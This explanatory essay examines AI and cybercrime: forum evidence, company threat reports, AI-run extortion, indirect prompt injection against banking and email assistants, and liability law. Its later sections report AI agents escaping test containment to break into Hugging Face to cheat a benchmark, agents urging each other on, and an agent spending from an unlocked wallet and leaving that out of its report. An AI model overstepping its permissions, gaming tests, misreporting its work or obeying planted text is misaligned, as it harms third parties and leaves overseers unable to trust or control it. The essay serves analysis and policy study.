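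Some of these schemes soon neared saturation. Website owners complained from 2024 that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and they responded by producing more pages, each of which earned less. Romance scammers thought some potential victims now preferred to talk to a chatbot. Others advised charging more for conversations with a real woman, because customers had begun to suspect that they were otherwise talking to a machine.

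AI could also take over the dull maintenance that limits booter services, but Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI agents to set up servers, run attack services or cash out, and nobody selling such help. At least on the open forums, AI had not taken over this work by the end of 2025.

### Two scenarios for the criminal economy

Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with two hypothetical futures. They call the more extreme one the "Stand-Alone Complex", after the Japanese science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*. One person would run a "crime-gang-in-a-box", a package of AI agents that does the work a gang now divides among specialists or buys from cybercrime-as-a-service sellers. People would still have to repair the tools and respond to the police. Offenders would also compete harder for what software cannot supply, such as infected computers and ways to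 receive payment.

The milder future is **vibercrime**, named after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. Skilled offenders work somewhat faster, and more beginners enter the market with badly made products full of security holes, but the criminal business changes little.

The study found small elements of both, and Hughes and colleagues thought that even "vibercriminal" might overstate the change so far. Their advice to industry, governments and police was "don't panic". The University of Edinburgh says the paper passed peer review for a workshop in June 2026. Collier, who works at the university, said the immediate danger came from companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems.

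They also suggest that AI may affect cybercrime most through the job market, if programmers who lose their work turn to fraud. This would increase the number of willing offenders, a number that routine activity theory takes as given. A forecaster who watches only tools and targets would miss the increase.

### What the AI companies found

One of the best-known cases happened during the period the forum study covers. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said that a hacker had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included health care, emergency services, government and religious institutions, according to The Japan Times (2025), and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. The hacker may have collected much less.

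OODA Loop reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said one person could now do what had once taken a team. But Klein prefaced this with "If you're a sophisticated actor", which fits the forum finding that AI mainly helps people who already have skills. Other cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) include the sale of AI-written ransomware and North Koreans who used AI to hold remote jobs fraudulently.

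OpenAI's reports are closer to the forum study. In October 2025 the company saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) said that offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. The case studies in the full report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), are mostly about scams and covert propaganda. In a case from August, a Cambodian operation used ChatGPT for romance, investment and fake-police fraud (TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*). The October report was about Russian and Iranian propaganda (Antoniuk 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so this mix of cases does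 not show that hackers avoid its models.

Google's summaries changed a lot within six months. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were using malware that calls on AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The February edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), was about productivity gains again. In May, the team wrote of "industrial-scale" use. Such phrases are a poor measure of a trend, and individual cases are more informative.

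The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first time the team found criminals with a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw that it believes they developed with AI. The criminals planned to use the attack against many victims at once, but Google told the software's maker and may have stopped them. The attack bypassed the second step of a login, so they would still have needed a valid password.

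Google's main evidence was the style of the code, which had textbook explanations and an invented severity score. That is good evidence that AI wrote the code, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw. Google adds that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a kind that language models are good at spotting and older scanning tools tend to miss.

### Extortion with AI agents in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, starting almost exactly where the forum data stop. Several cases involve suspected members of ShinyHunters, a loose group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the intruder stole data in bulk within hours of first gaining access.

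One French-speaking activist attacked 42 political parties, media organisations and related targets, and got into at least 14 of them. The activist then built a search service that let anyone look up people connected with a political movement. Russian spies used AI agents to rebuild their malware whenever security software detected it. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, used AI to search continuously for unknown software flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in one month.

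Anthropic still agrees with the forum researchers that the attacks were familiar. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched systems. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned the stolen data into money, and in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step. According to Anthropic, the change was cheaper labour, which made it worthwhile to attack less valuable targets.

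The break-even sum for scam calls can show how much this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extorting one organisation takes 100 hours of work at $50 an hour. The offender spends 80 hours breaking in and searching the data, and 20 hours bargaining and collecting the money. If one victim in 20 pays, the payment has to be at least

100 × $50 × 20 = $100,000

If AI agents cut the 80 hours to 8 and cost $100 to run, the break-even payment falls to

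(28 × $50 + $100) × 20 = $30,000

Many smaller organisations could afford that. But even if the agents did all the hacking for free, the 20 hours of bargaining would keep the break-even payment at $20,000. To lower it further, AI would have to take over the negotiation as well, or persuade more victims to pay.

In the same example, an offender who uses somebody else's AI account saves only the $100, which lowers the break-even payment by $2,000. Stolen accounts are probably more useful as a disguise than as a way to save money, because the activity appears to come from the real customer. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen access. Hughes and colleagues had already found an active trade in chatbot accounts on the forums.

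Ransomware investigators are also beginning to find AI agents in attacks. In November 2026 the security company Bitdefender described an attack on European schools carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu calls it the first such case the company has investigated.

### The model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* quotes *Fortune* as saying that the company was worried about what bad actors would do with it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software before attackers had anything comparable.

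*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found from public evidence that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. If other developers kept to the trend, they would have reached the same ability by about November 2026, so the restriction probably gave defenders months rather than years.

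Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Fable's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. By the end of August, Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging, but Fable had been public for less than three months, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

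The offenders in Anthropic's September report were using the company's ordinary models and did not need the restricted one. One Russian-speaking extortionist still tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased version of Claude, and all failed. At least some criminals seem to expect better models to be worth the effort.

### Why the two bodies of evidence differ

The forums and the company reports mostly cover different people. Anyone can join the forums in CrimeBB, and Hughes and colleagues accept that they cannot see invitation-only groups or people who talk only in private. The company reports focus on organised extortionists, spies and unusually capable individuals. This difference probably explains why a hacker could extort 17 organisations in the summer of 2025 even though AI had not transformed the forums.

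Timing explains more of the gap. Much of the forum discussion concerns the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and threads about AI coding assistants became more common only later. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group whose AI agents carried out much of an attack on their own. By September 2026, it had found attackers of every class it investigated working this way, partly because anyone could get free agent frameworks for security testing. Hughes and colleagues allowed for this, warning that a major innovation might break through in 2026.

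Their strongest argument is that nobody on the forums is selling tools, guides or services built on AI, as somebody would be if it really helped with hacking. Earlier crimes support this, since the phishing program AOHell had dozens of imitators within nine months. But when forum members asked for bots that could browse online shops like a human, others told them to use the agents that legitimate companies already offered. A criminal who can rent a capable agent directly has little reason to buy one on a forum, so the missing market is weaker evidence than it would have been for older tools.

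Commercial incentives affect the company reports because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, security firms have an interest in presenting small experiments as a major phenomenon. Surveys of ransomware victims are also a good reason for caution. In July, Palmer reported that two-thirds of victims said AI had made the attacks more effective (*Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, 2026). In October, the security firm Semperis found in a poll of 1,200 professionals that 84 percent of victims said their attackers had used AI (CBS News, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*).

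Victims seldom see how an attacker worked, so these surveys largely measure what people believe. The 84 percent may include attacks in which AI only polished an email. It does not mean that AI agents commonly break into networks. If they did, Bitdefender would probably have seen its first partly automated case before November.

Anthropic has mixed incentives, because a report that its model can do the work of a team of hackers both advertises the model and embarrasses the company. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. They show that a kind of attack has happened, but not how often, because the report does not give the total number of attacks. The forum researchers are not selling anything, but Collier had argued for years that most cybercrime is boring and unoriginal, and the study's conclusions fit that view.

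### Which forum findings still hold

| Forum finding, up to December 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI helps most with spam, bots and romance fraud | Probably still true of low-level offenders |
| "Dark AI" products deliver little | Holds; offenders prefer stolen or resold access to mainstream models |
| Beginners gain little | Disputed |
| Safeguards slow misuse down | Partly holds; stolen accounts help offenders to hide |
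| No credible case of AI finding new flaws | Overtaken in May 2026 |
| Hardly any use of agents to run a crime | Overtaken for break-ins and data theft, but not for collecting money |
| No major disruption of the criminal economy | Not yet measurable for 2026 |

The dispute over whether AI lets beginners carry out sophisticated attacks matters most for a forecast, because beginners far outnumber skilled hackers. Anthropic claims that such attacks no longer require skilled attackers, and it describes extortionists who often did not understand the systems they were robbing. But its clearest examples include a state espionage group and computing students, one of whom had been an intern at a security company. The French-speaking activist is a better example of what one person can do, though it is unknown how much that person could have done without AI. None of these cases shows a complete novice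 running a successful extortion campaign.

The forecast of a gang in a box has therefore come partly true. Individuals can run attacks that used to need a team, but they assemble and direct the AI agents themselves, and people still do the negotiating and money laundering. Nobody has documented a package that a beginner can buy and leave running to make money. If one appears and works, the number of extortionists could grow quickly, and the vibercrime scenario would clearly be too mild.

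None of these reports describes the self-spreading ransomware that forecasters imagined in 2020. The FBI also received slightly fewer ransomware complaints in 2025 than in 2021. But most of the new evidence concerns 2026, and some of it concerns thieves who threaten to publish stolen data without locking any files. Counts of ransomware complaints may miss such cases.

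## What new crimes do AI agents make possible?

In the extortion cases of 2026, people chose the victims and collected the money, and AI agents did much of the work in between. Agents may also lead to crimes with no close precedent. An offender can steal from people by misleading the agents that act for them, or can leave an agent to run a fraud unsupervised. Since the summer of 2026, there has also been good evidence that agents sometimes break into other people's computers without being asked.

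### Deceiving the agent instead of its owner

The language model inside an agent takes in its owner's request, and the web pages and emails it reads, as one stream of text. It has no fully reliable way to tell its owner's orders from text written by a stranger. Offenders can therefore plant instructions where an agent will read them, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. A person who read the same instructions would probably find them odd and ignore them. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* points out that the attack requires no stolen password or phishing link.

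Bank payments are a good example, because anyone can write a message in the description of a transfer. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a security company's test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. A two-cent payment with a suitable description was enough to make the bank's assistant pass on a phishing message when the customer asked about recent transactions. No customer lost money in the test.

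Other researchers have found the same weakness elsewhere. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a business's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers. In July 2026 four research teams misled AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all by exploiting the same flaw (Constantin 2026, *AI agent security*). By August, criminals were developing their own tools for such attacks (Underhill 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*).

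There is much less evidence of actual theft. One of the larger losses of 2026 seems to have been an accident. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes a trading agent that sent somebody $250,000 instead of a small tip. The user is responsible for such mistakes. The case shows how much an agent can lose in one transaction, but not that criminals are already causing such losses.

Even so, agents are probably the clearest new target that AI has created. Offenders could already deceive people, who might become suspicious, or exploit programs, which do only what their code allows. An agent is a program that offenders can deceive in ordinary language. A text that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead many others too, whereas a telephone swindler has to persuade each victim separately. This method would disappear if agents did, so it is a new crime even by Wall's elimination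 test. It is not yet clear whether it will last. Tools are in development and few thefts are known, which is roughly where phishing was just before AOHell appeared.

### Who guards an agent's permissions?

In terms of routine activity theory, the offender is whoever plants text to manipulate the agent, and the target is the agent's permission to spend money or read private data. The missing guardian is the owner, who uses an agent to avoid watching every step. Delegating to an agent leaves an account unattended, much as going out to work left homes empty in Cohen and Felson's study.

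A sum with invented numbers shows which defences matter most. Suppose 100,000 shopping agents read a planted text, one in 1,000 follows it, and each may spend $200 without asking its owner. The offender takes

100,000 × 0.001 × $200 = $20,000

If developers make agents ten times harder to mislead, the offender still takes $2,000, far more than it costs to post a web page. If owners instead limit unapproved payments to $10, the offender takes $1,000, even though the agents are as easy to mislead as before. It is therefore better to limit what each agent can lose, or to require approval before it pays anyone new.

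Banks could act as guardians if they knew whose agent they were dealing with. When software logs in with the right password, a bank cannot easily tell whether the customer or a thief sent it. A draft bill outlined by Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) would require agents to show websites that they have valid authorisation, and would set up a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents. These measures would help more against impostors than against planted text, because an agent misled by such text still has its owner's authorisation.

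Lawyers disagree about whether planting the text is itself a crime. An article in Cornell Policy Review argues that cybercrime law, which deals mainly with unauthorised access, does not cover the method. A Lawfare article argues that manipulating an AI system can already violate the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The dispute matters most before anyone has lost anything, because older offences apply once money has been taken. English law, for example, has recognised since 2006 that a person can commit fraud by making a false statement to a machine.

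### A fraud that runs unattended

An agent that works for a criminal raises fewer legal questions but could have a larger effect on the number of crimes. A suspected Chinese state group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 came closest to running such an agent unattended. The group automated 80 to 90 percent of an operation against about thirty targets, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and national security.

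If those figures describe labour, the last part of the human work is the most important to watch. An offender who still does 20 percent of the work can run five operations in the time one used to take, while one who does 10 percent can run ten and one who does 1 percent can run a hundred. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation would therefore add far more crime than going from 80 to 90, if the offender's time is what limits the operation. Many frauds would instead be limited by the number of accounts available to receive the money.

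*A Criminology of Machines* describes a hypothetical bank fraud carried out entirely by AI agents. One agent would search social media for susceptible people, another would build relationships with them, a third would extract their login details and a fourth would make the transfers. Smaller, cheaper models might let mid-level gangs or individuals run such a scheme. Nobody has yet documented a fraud like this that ran from start to finish without a person directing it.

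An agent could also hire people for the steps that software cannot do, such as collecting a parcel or opening an account in person. This is still mostly hypothetical. A hired stranger who does not know the purpose of the task usually commits no crime, and courts have long treated whoever uses an unknowing helper as the offender. A gang that replaces its members with software and hired strangers also takes on a new risk, because any of the strangers may become suspicious and go to the police.

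In a fraud run by an AI agent, the offender is the person who launched the agent, and the targets are the same as in any other fraud. The guardians who could prevent it are banks and, unless the model is open-weight, the AI company. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* concludes that using AI hardly changes a person's criminal liability. Someone who used an agent to defraud people would normally be guilty even if the agent continued after their arrest.

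Convicting the company that supplied the agent is much harder. *Artificial Guilt?* compares two American prosecutions. Managers of the classified-advertising site Backpage went to prison or pleaded guilty after staff edited prostitution advertisements to get past the rules. The delivery company FedEx kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies despite warnings, but prosecutors dropped their case against it four days into the trial. Offering the same service to everyone, including known criminals, is not usually enough to show that a company wanted the crime to succeed.

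### Treating agents as social actors

Criminologists normally assume that a person is behind every crime. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Gian Maria Campedelli argues that they should also study AI agents as social actors, because agents increasingly interact without a person in between. Campedelli draws on actor-network theory, an approach in sociology that explains events by tracing how people and things affect one another. A speed bump, for example, changes how people drive although it has no intentions.

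Campedelli describes three dimensions of AI agents' agency, without crediting them with consciousness or intentions. Computational agency is the ability to plan and act without step-by-step instructions. Social agency is the ability to affect people and other agents. Legal agency is a status with rights and duties, which no agent has.

Campedelli expects several dangers when many agents interact. Agents may pick up harmful behaviour from each other, much as people learn crime from friends, but faster and without guilt to hold them back. Investigators may be unable to explain what happened inside one agent or how the group arrived at its result. Agents that behave well individually may also do something unlawful together. Campedelli calls this "unplanned emergent deviance" and distinguishes it from groups of agents built for crime.

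The real cases behind this argument involve systems older and simpler than today's agents. Pricing software in the German petrol market learned to keep prices high without being told to. Competition law mainly punishes companies for agreeing on prices, so price rises without an agreement may be legal. Campedelli allows for this by separating deviant, unlawful and criminal behaviour. The petrol case is therefore better evidence of unplanned harm than of crime.

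In January 2026, Maras still described "crimes by the machine" as a future development, and expected that it would be hard to assign liability and find remedies. The first well-documented incidents occurred within months.

### Acts that nobody ordered

| Who ran the agents | What the agents did | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to June 2026 | Took over a German wiki as a message board | Reuters reported it and OpenAI then confirmed it |
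| OpenAI, 26 June 2026 | Spent test cryptocurrency from a wallet without permission | OpenAI found it in an audit on 25 September |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Broke into the AI platform Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI identified its agents five days later |
| Anthropic, disclosed after July 2026 | Broke into three organisations during tests | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Meta, disclosed by September 2026 | Broke into another company during a test | Meta disclosed it and blamed a misconfiguration |
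| Customers of several American banks, reported October 2026 | Acted in bank accounts beyond the users' instructions | Bank sources told reporters |

The Hugging Face break-in is the best documented case. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models had weaker safeguards than its products and were not supposed to be able to reach the internet. The agents reached it anyway and searched other companies' systems for solutions to the test. The non-profit evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

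OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes dangerous actions by AI agents "that no human directed". The agents obtained some private data. Most broke in because they wrongly believed that the test would also check their method. They already had the correct answers, so the attack did not improve their scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the group continued.

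Some of this closely matches what Campedelli expected. The agents divided the work and adopted each other's goals. When one paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. But OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during the main model's training, which had reinforced it, so the agents' misconduct did not come only from working as a group.

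The wallet incident apparently did not need a group. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked a model to get a trading app running on a test network. The model could not get free test tokens, so it found a wallet it could open with a publicly known password and used it to pay the fees. The tokens were worth almost nothing, but the model left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI did not notice for three months. The company's public list of such incidents had 19 entries by mid-October.

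The wiki case is less clear, because the accounts conflict. The agents first managed to edit the site on 24 May, and the editing stopped on 22 June (SiliconANGLE). Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff. The company said it had historically treated such behaviour as a research matter (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

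The reports from banks are the weakest evidence, since *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) relies on anonymous sources. If confirmed, these reports would also be the most worrying, because they concern ordinary customers rather than laboratory tests. Nearly all the other cases happened while companies were testing or developing models, often without the usual safeguards, so they show what agents can do but not how often agents do it in normal use.

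### A crime without a motivated offender

These incidents fit routine activity theory badly because they lack a motivated offender. The agents had a task they could not complete as instructed. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before.

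Cohen and Felson could take the supply of willing offenders as given, but companies partly determine how many AI agents are willing to offend through the tasks they set and the behaviour they reward in training. An agent that can report failure without penalty has less reason to look for a way around an obstacle. Its target is whatever holds the thing it needs to finish the task, such as a password, a file or a few tokens, so the victim need not be rich or careless.

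The company that runs the agents is also their main guardian, and OpenAI was slow in this role. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but its security alert came only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. A volunteer moderator on the German wiki spotted the odd traffic in June and started to delete it.

Legislators and scholars want stronger safeguards. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to suspend them. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law. That might have prevented the wallet incident, but only if the agent had recognized that the spending was unlawful. According to its logs, the agent considered whether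 it had permission, then treated the tokens' lack of value as a good enough reason to go ahead.

### Why intent is the obstacle

Most serious offences require a prohibited act and a guilty mind, meaning that the offender intended or knew what made the act criminal. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the break-in, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

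A break-in by AI agents is harder to prosecute than the same break-in by a person. Federal prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, but courts do not recognise a machine as having a mind, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the current statute.

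King and colleagues described in 2019 how an autonomous machine can separate the criminal act from the guilty mind, or leave no guilty mind at all. They also relay a warning that complex software gives people a reason to avoid learning what it is doing, because knowing less makes it easier to deny liability.

### Who could answer for an agent?

The simplest way to assign responsibility for an AI agent's crime is to treat the agent as the instrument of whoever uses it. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, quotes the traditional view that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". This view is right when someone uses an agent to commit fraud, but less convincing when an agent departs from a lawful task. Under agency law, an agent has only the rights it needs for its task, so a user who asks for a working app has not authorised the agent to steal.

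Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is testing how far a user's permission extends. Perplexity's shopping agent kept using Amazon's site after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. A federal judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken hacking law and ordered it to stop, but an appeal court suspended the order. The International Center for Law & Economics expects Amazon to win but doubts that a hacking statute is the right law for such disputes.

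Another answer is to punish carelessness. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer, hesitantly compares the companies to a tiger owner who did not lock the cage. There is a precedent involving dogs in California, where Marjorie Knoller ignored about thirty incidents and repeated warnings about two large dogs before they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted Knoller of murder and manslaughter. But a jury acquitted Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank, and prosecutors declined to charge Uber after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian.

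Most commentators think the first break-in was not criminal recklessness. The law professor Ryan Calo told a broadcaster that a crime would require the company to have been at least reckless, and he thought a criminal case was unlikely to succeed (Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026)). Above the Law, a legal news site, notes that removing safeguards is standard practice in such tests and that OpenAI had tried to contain the model, though it finds this answer unsatisfying. The attorney Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident can plead ignorance. This seems right, and it makes OpenAI's late-May observations important because they came before the break-in. A court would want to know who saw them and what those people understood.

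Negligence is easier to establish in a civil case, where the penalty is money, but a defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did (Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*). Since January 2026, defendants in California can no longer argue that their AI caused the harm autonomously. A non-profit group relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI in September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Because the plaintiffs are suing under a hacking law, they must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

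Company liability would be hard to apply to crimes by AI agents. American companies have been liable for their employees' crimes since a 1909 Supreme Court decision, provided the employee acted within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A Canadian tribunal applied a similar idea in 2024 when it held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot, but that was a civil case. Mondaq points out that corporate crime depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, which an AI agent cannot supply. The agents at Hugging Face would also fail the benefit requirement, because they were cheating on OpenAI's own test, which made its results less useful to the company.

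Two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, have introduced a bill that would create new offences by making operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese report, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack (葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

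"Should have known" is a low threshold for a crime. Companies now test their models for hacking ability, so nearly every leading developer would meet it, and cases would depend on whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. Some scholars would go further and drop the requirement of fault. King and colleagues report the objection that the criminal law is entitled to condemn only people who had a guilty mind. A compromise that only lowers the threshold may produce a punishment too light for the victim and too heavy for the defendant.

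### The case that existing law is enough

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already covers agents that act on their own. The firm's main precedent is the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through American university, government and military computers in 1988 without further direction from him. The firm also cites a 2021 ruling that let a claim against Porsche go ahead after a remote software update caused unintended damage to a car.

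The Morris and Porsche cases are weaker precedents than they seem. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and only the damage was unintended, while Porsche meant to send its update. OpenAI, however, tried to keep its agents off the internet, so it didn't intend the access itself. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, suggests that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

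Existing law seems sufficient for most of what criminals can do with agents today. A person who steals by planting text for an agent to read, or who launches an automated fraud, has the necessary intent. The gap is in harmful acts that no one told the agent to commit, and even then the victims can sue. The FBI director, Kash Patel, has suggested concentrating on people who create models in order to commit crimes, which would leave accidents during testing to the civil courts. That may be enough when the harm is small, but damages would do little for the victims if an agent disrupted a hospital.

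The Hawley–Murphy bill followed Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack by about eleven weeks, a far quicker response than the one to sexual deepfakes. Most bills never pass, but if this one does, the law will for once have caught up while only a few cases were known.

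## How can the growth of a new crime be estimated in numbers?

There are still too few break-ins by AI agents to calculate a growth rate. Other AI crimes already produce thousands of reports a year. A forecaster can project the trend in those reports forward, but has to separate growth in the crime from growth in the reporting.

### Four reasons why a count can rise

The number of reports about a crime that involves AI is the product of four things:

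reports = crimes × share noticed × share reported × share labelled

The share noticed is the fraction of crimes that somebody recognises as crimes. The share reported is the fraction of noticed crimes that reach the police or another body that keeps count. The share labelled is the fraction of reports that somebody marks as involving AI. In this example, which uses invented numbers, all four rise within a year.

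| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2-fold |
| Share noticed | 20% | 40% | 2-fold |
| Share reported | 10% | 15% | 1.5-fold |
| Share labelled | 30% | 50% | 1.67-fold |
| Labelled reports | 60 | 600 | 10-fold |

Reports of a new crime could rise tenfold even if the crime only doubled. The rest of the increase could plausibly come from changes in reporting, such as victims having read about the scam or the police having introduced a simpler form with a box for AI.

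If the three shares stay constant, reports grow at the same rate as the crime, however many cases go unreported. This helps because the true level of a crime is usually a guess. Older Americans reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, but the Federal Trade Commission's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) estimates the real loss at $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method.

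The share of crimes that victims report can change, though. Victims reported about one fraud in seven in the year to September 2024, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*. *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million* reports that the annual crime survey found 31 percent more fraud in the year to March 2025 than a year earlier. Over the same year, the number of frauds recorded by the reporting service Action Fraud fell by 4 percent, according to ONS, the national statistics office. An estimate based only on those records would therefore have shown a fall in fraud instead of a rise.

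ONS considers its crime survey better than police records for measuring long-term trends in fraud. A survey can count frauds that victims did not report to the police, but not frauds they never discovered. ONS has also left recorded fraud out of a bulletin while police match Action Fraud's data with data from the service that replaced it.

Labelling can distort a count even more. From 2023 to 2025, internet companies marked some files as AI-made, and staff at the charity NCMEC marked about 14 times as many. If the companies had marked as many as NCMEC did, their count would have been that much higher without any more crime.

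A forecaster can partly separate the four causes by comparing counts that depend on different causes. Analysts can find illegal images by searching the web even if victims don't come forward, and a victim survey doesn't rely on companies ticking a box. If both counts rise, the crime is probably rising too.

### How quickly do the reports double?

The simplest model is exponential growth, in which a number rises by the same percentage in every period:

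N(t) = N₀ × e^(k × t)

Here N(t) is the number of reports a year at time t, N₀ is the number at the start, t is the time in years, k is the growth rate and e is a constant, about 2.718. The number doubles every 0.693 ÷ k years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

NCMEC's reports linked to AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to about 400,000 in 2025, which is 85-fold. The natural logarithm of 85 is 4.44, so over two years k is 2.22, and the doubling time is

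0.693 ÷ 2.22 = 0.31 years, or roughly four months

If the reports kept doubling at this rate, there would be 34 million in 2027, 2.9 billion in 2029 and about 250 billion in 2031, or about 30 for every person alive. Even the 2027 figure is hard to believe, because NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025 (NCMEC, 2026).

The growth rate fell over the two years. Reports doubled about every three months between 2023 and 2024, but about every four and a half months between 2024 and 2025. NCMEC's first total for 2025, which included Amazon's reports, would have given a projection of 480 million for 2027 instead of 34 million.

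Other counts of AI-made sexual images give much longer doubling times. The Internet Watch Foundation's reports containing AI-made abuse images doubled in about nine months, and British children's reports of faked images of themselves are doubling in a little under a year. The foundation's total of criminal AI images and videos would take more than five years to double at its 2025 growth rate. These counts measure different things, so a forecaster who quotes a doubling time has to say which count it comes from.

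### Why early data do not show the ceiling

No crime can grow exponentially for long, because it eventually reaches saturation. Forecasters often describe this with the logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

N(t) = L ÷ (1 + A × e^(−k × t))

L is the ceiling that N approaches, and k and t mean the same as before. A is (L − N₀) ÷ N₀, which makes the curve start at N₀. Growth is almost exponential while N is far below L. In absolute terms, it is fastest when N reaches half of L, and then it slows.

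Suppose a crime starts at 100 cases a year and at first doubles every year. The table shows how the yearly number of cases would grow with a ceiling of 10,000, a ceiling of a million, and no ceiling.

| Year | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 198 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 748 | 799 | 800 |
| 6 | 3,926 | 6,360 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 9,118 | 92,896 | 102,400 |

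The first two columns differ by about 7 percent after three years, which is less than the error in most crime statistics, and by a factor of ten after ten years.

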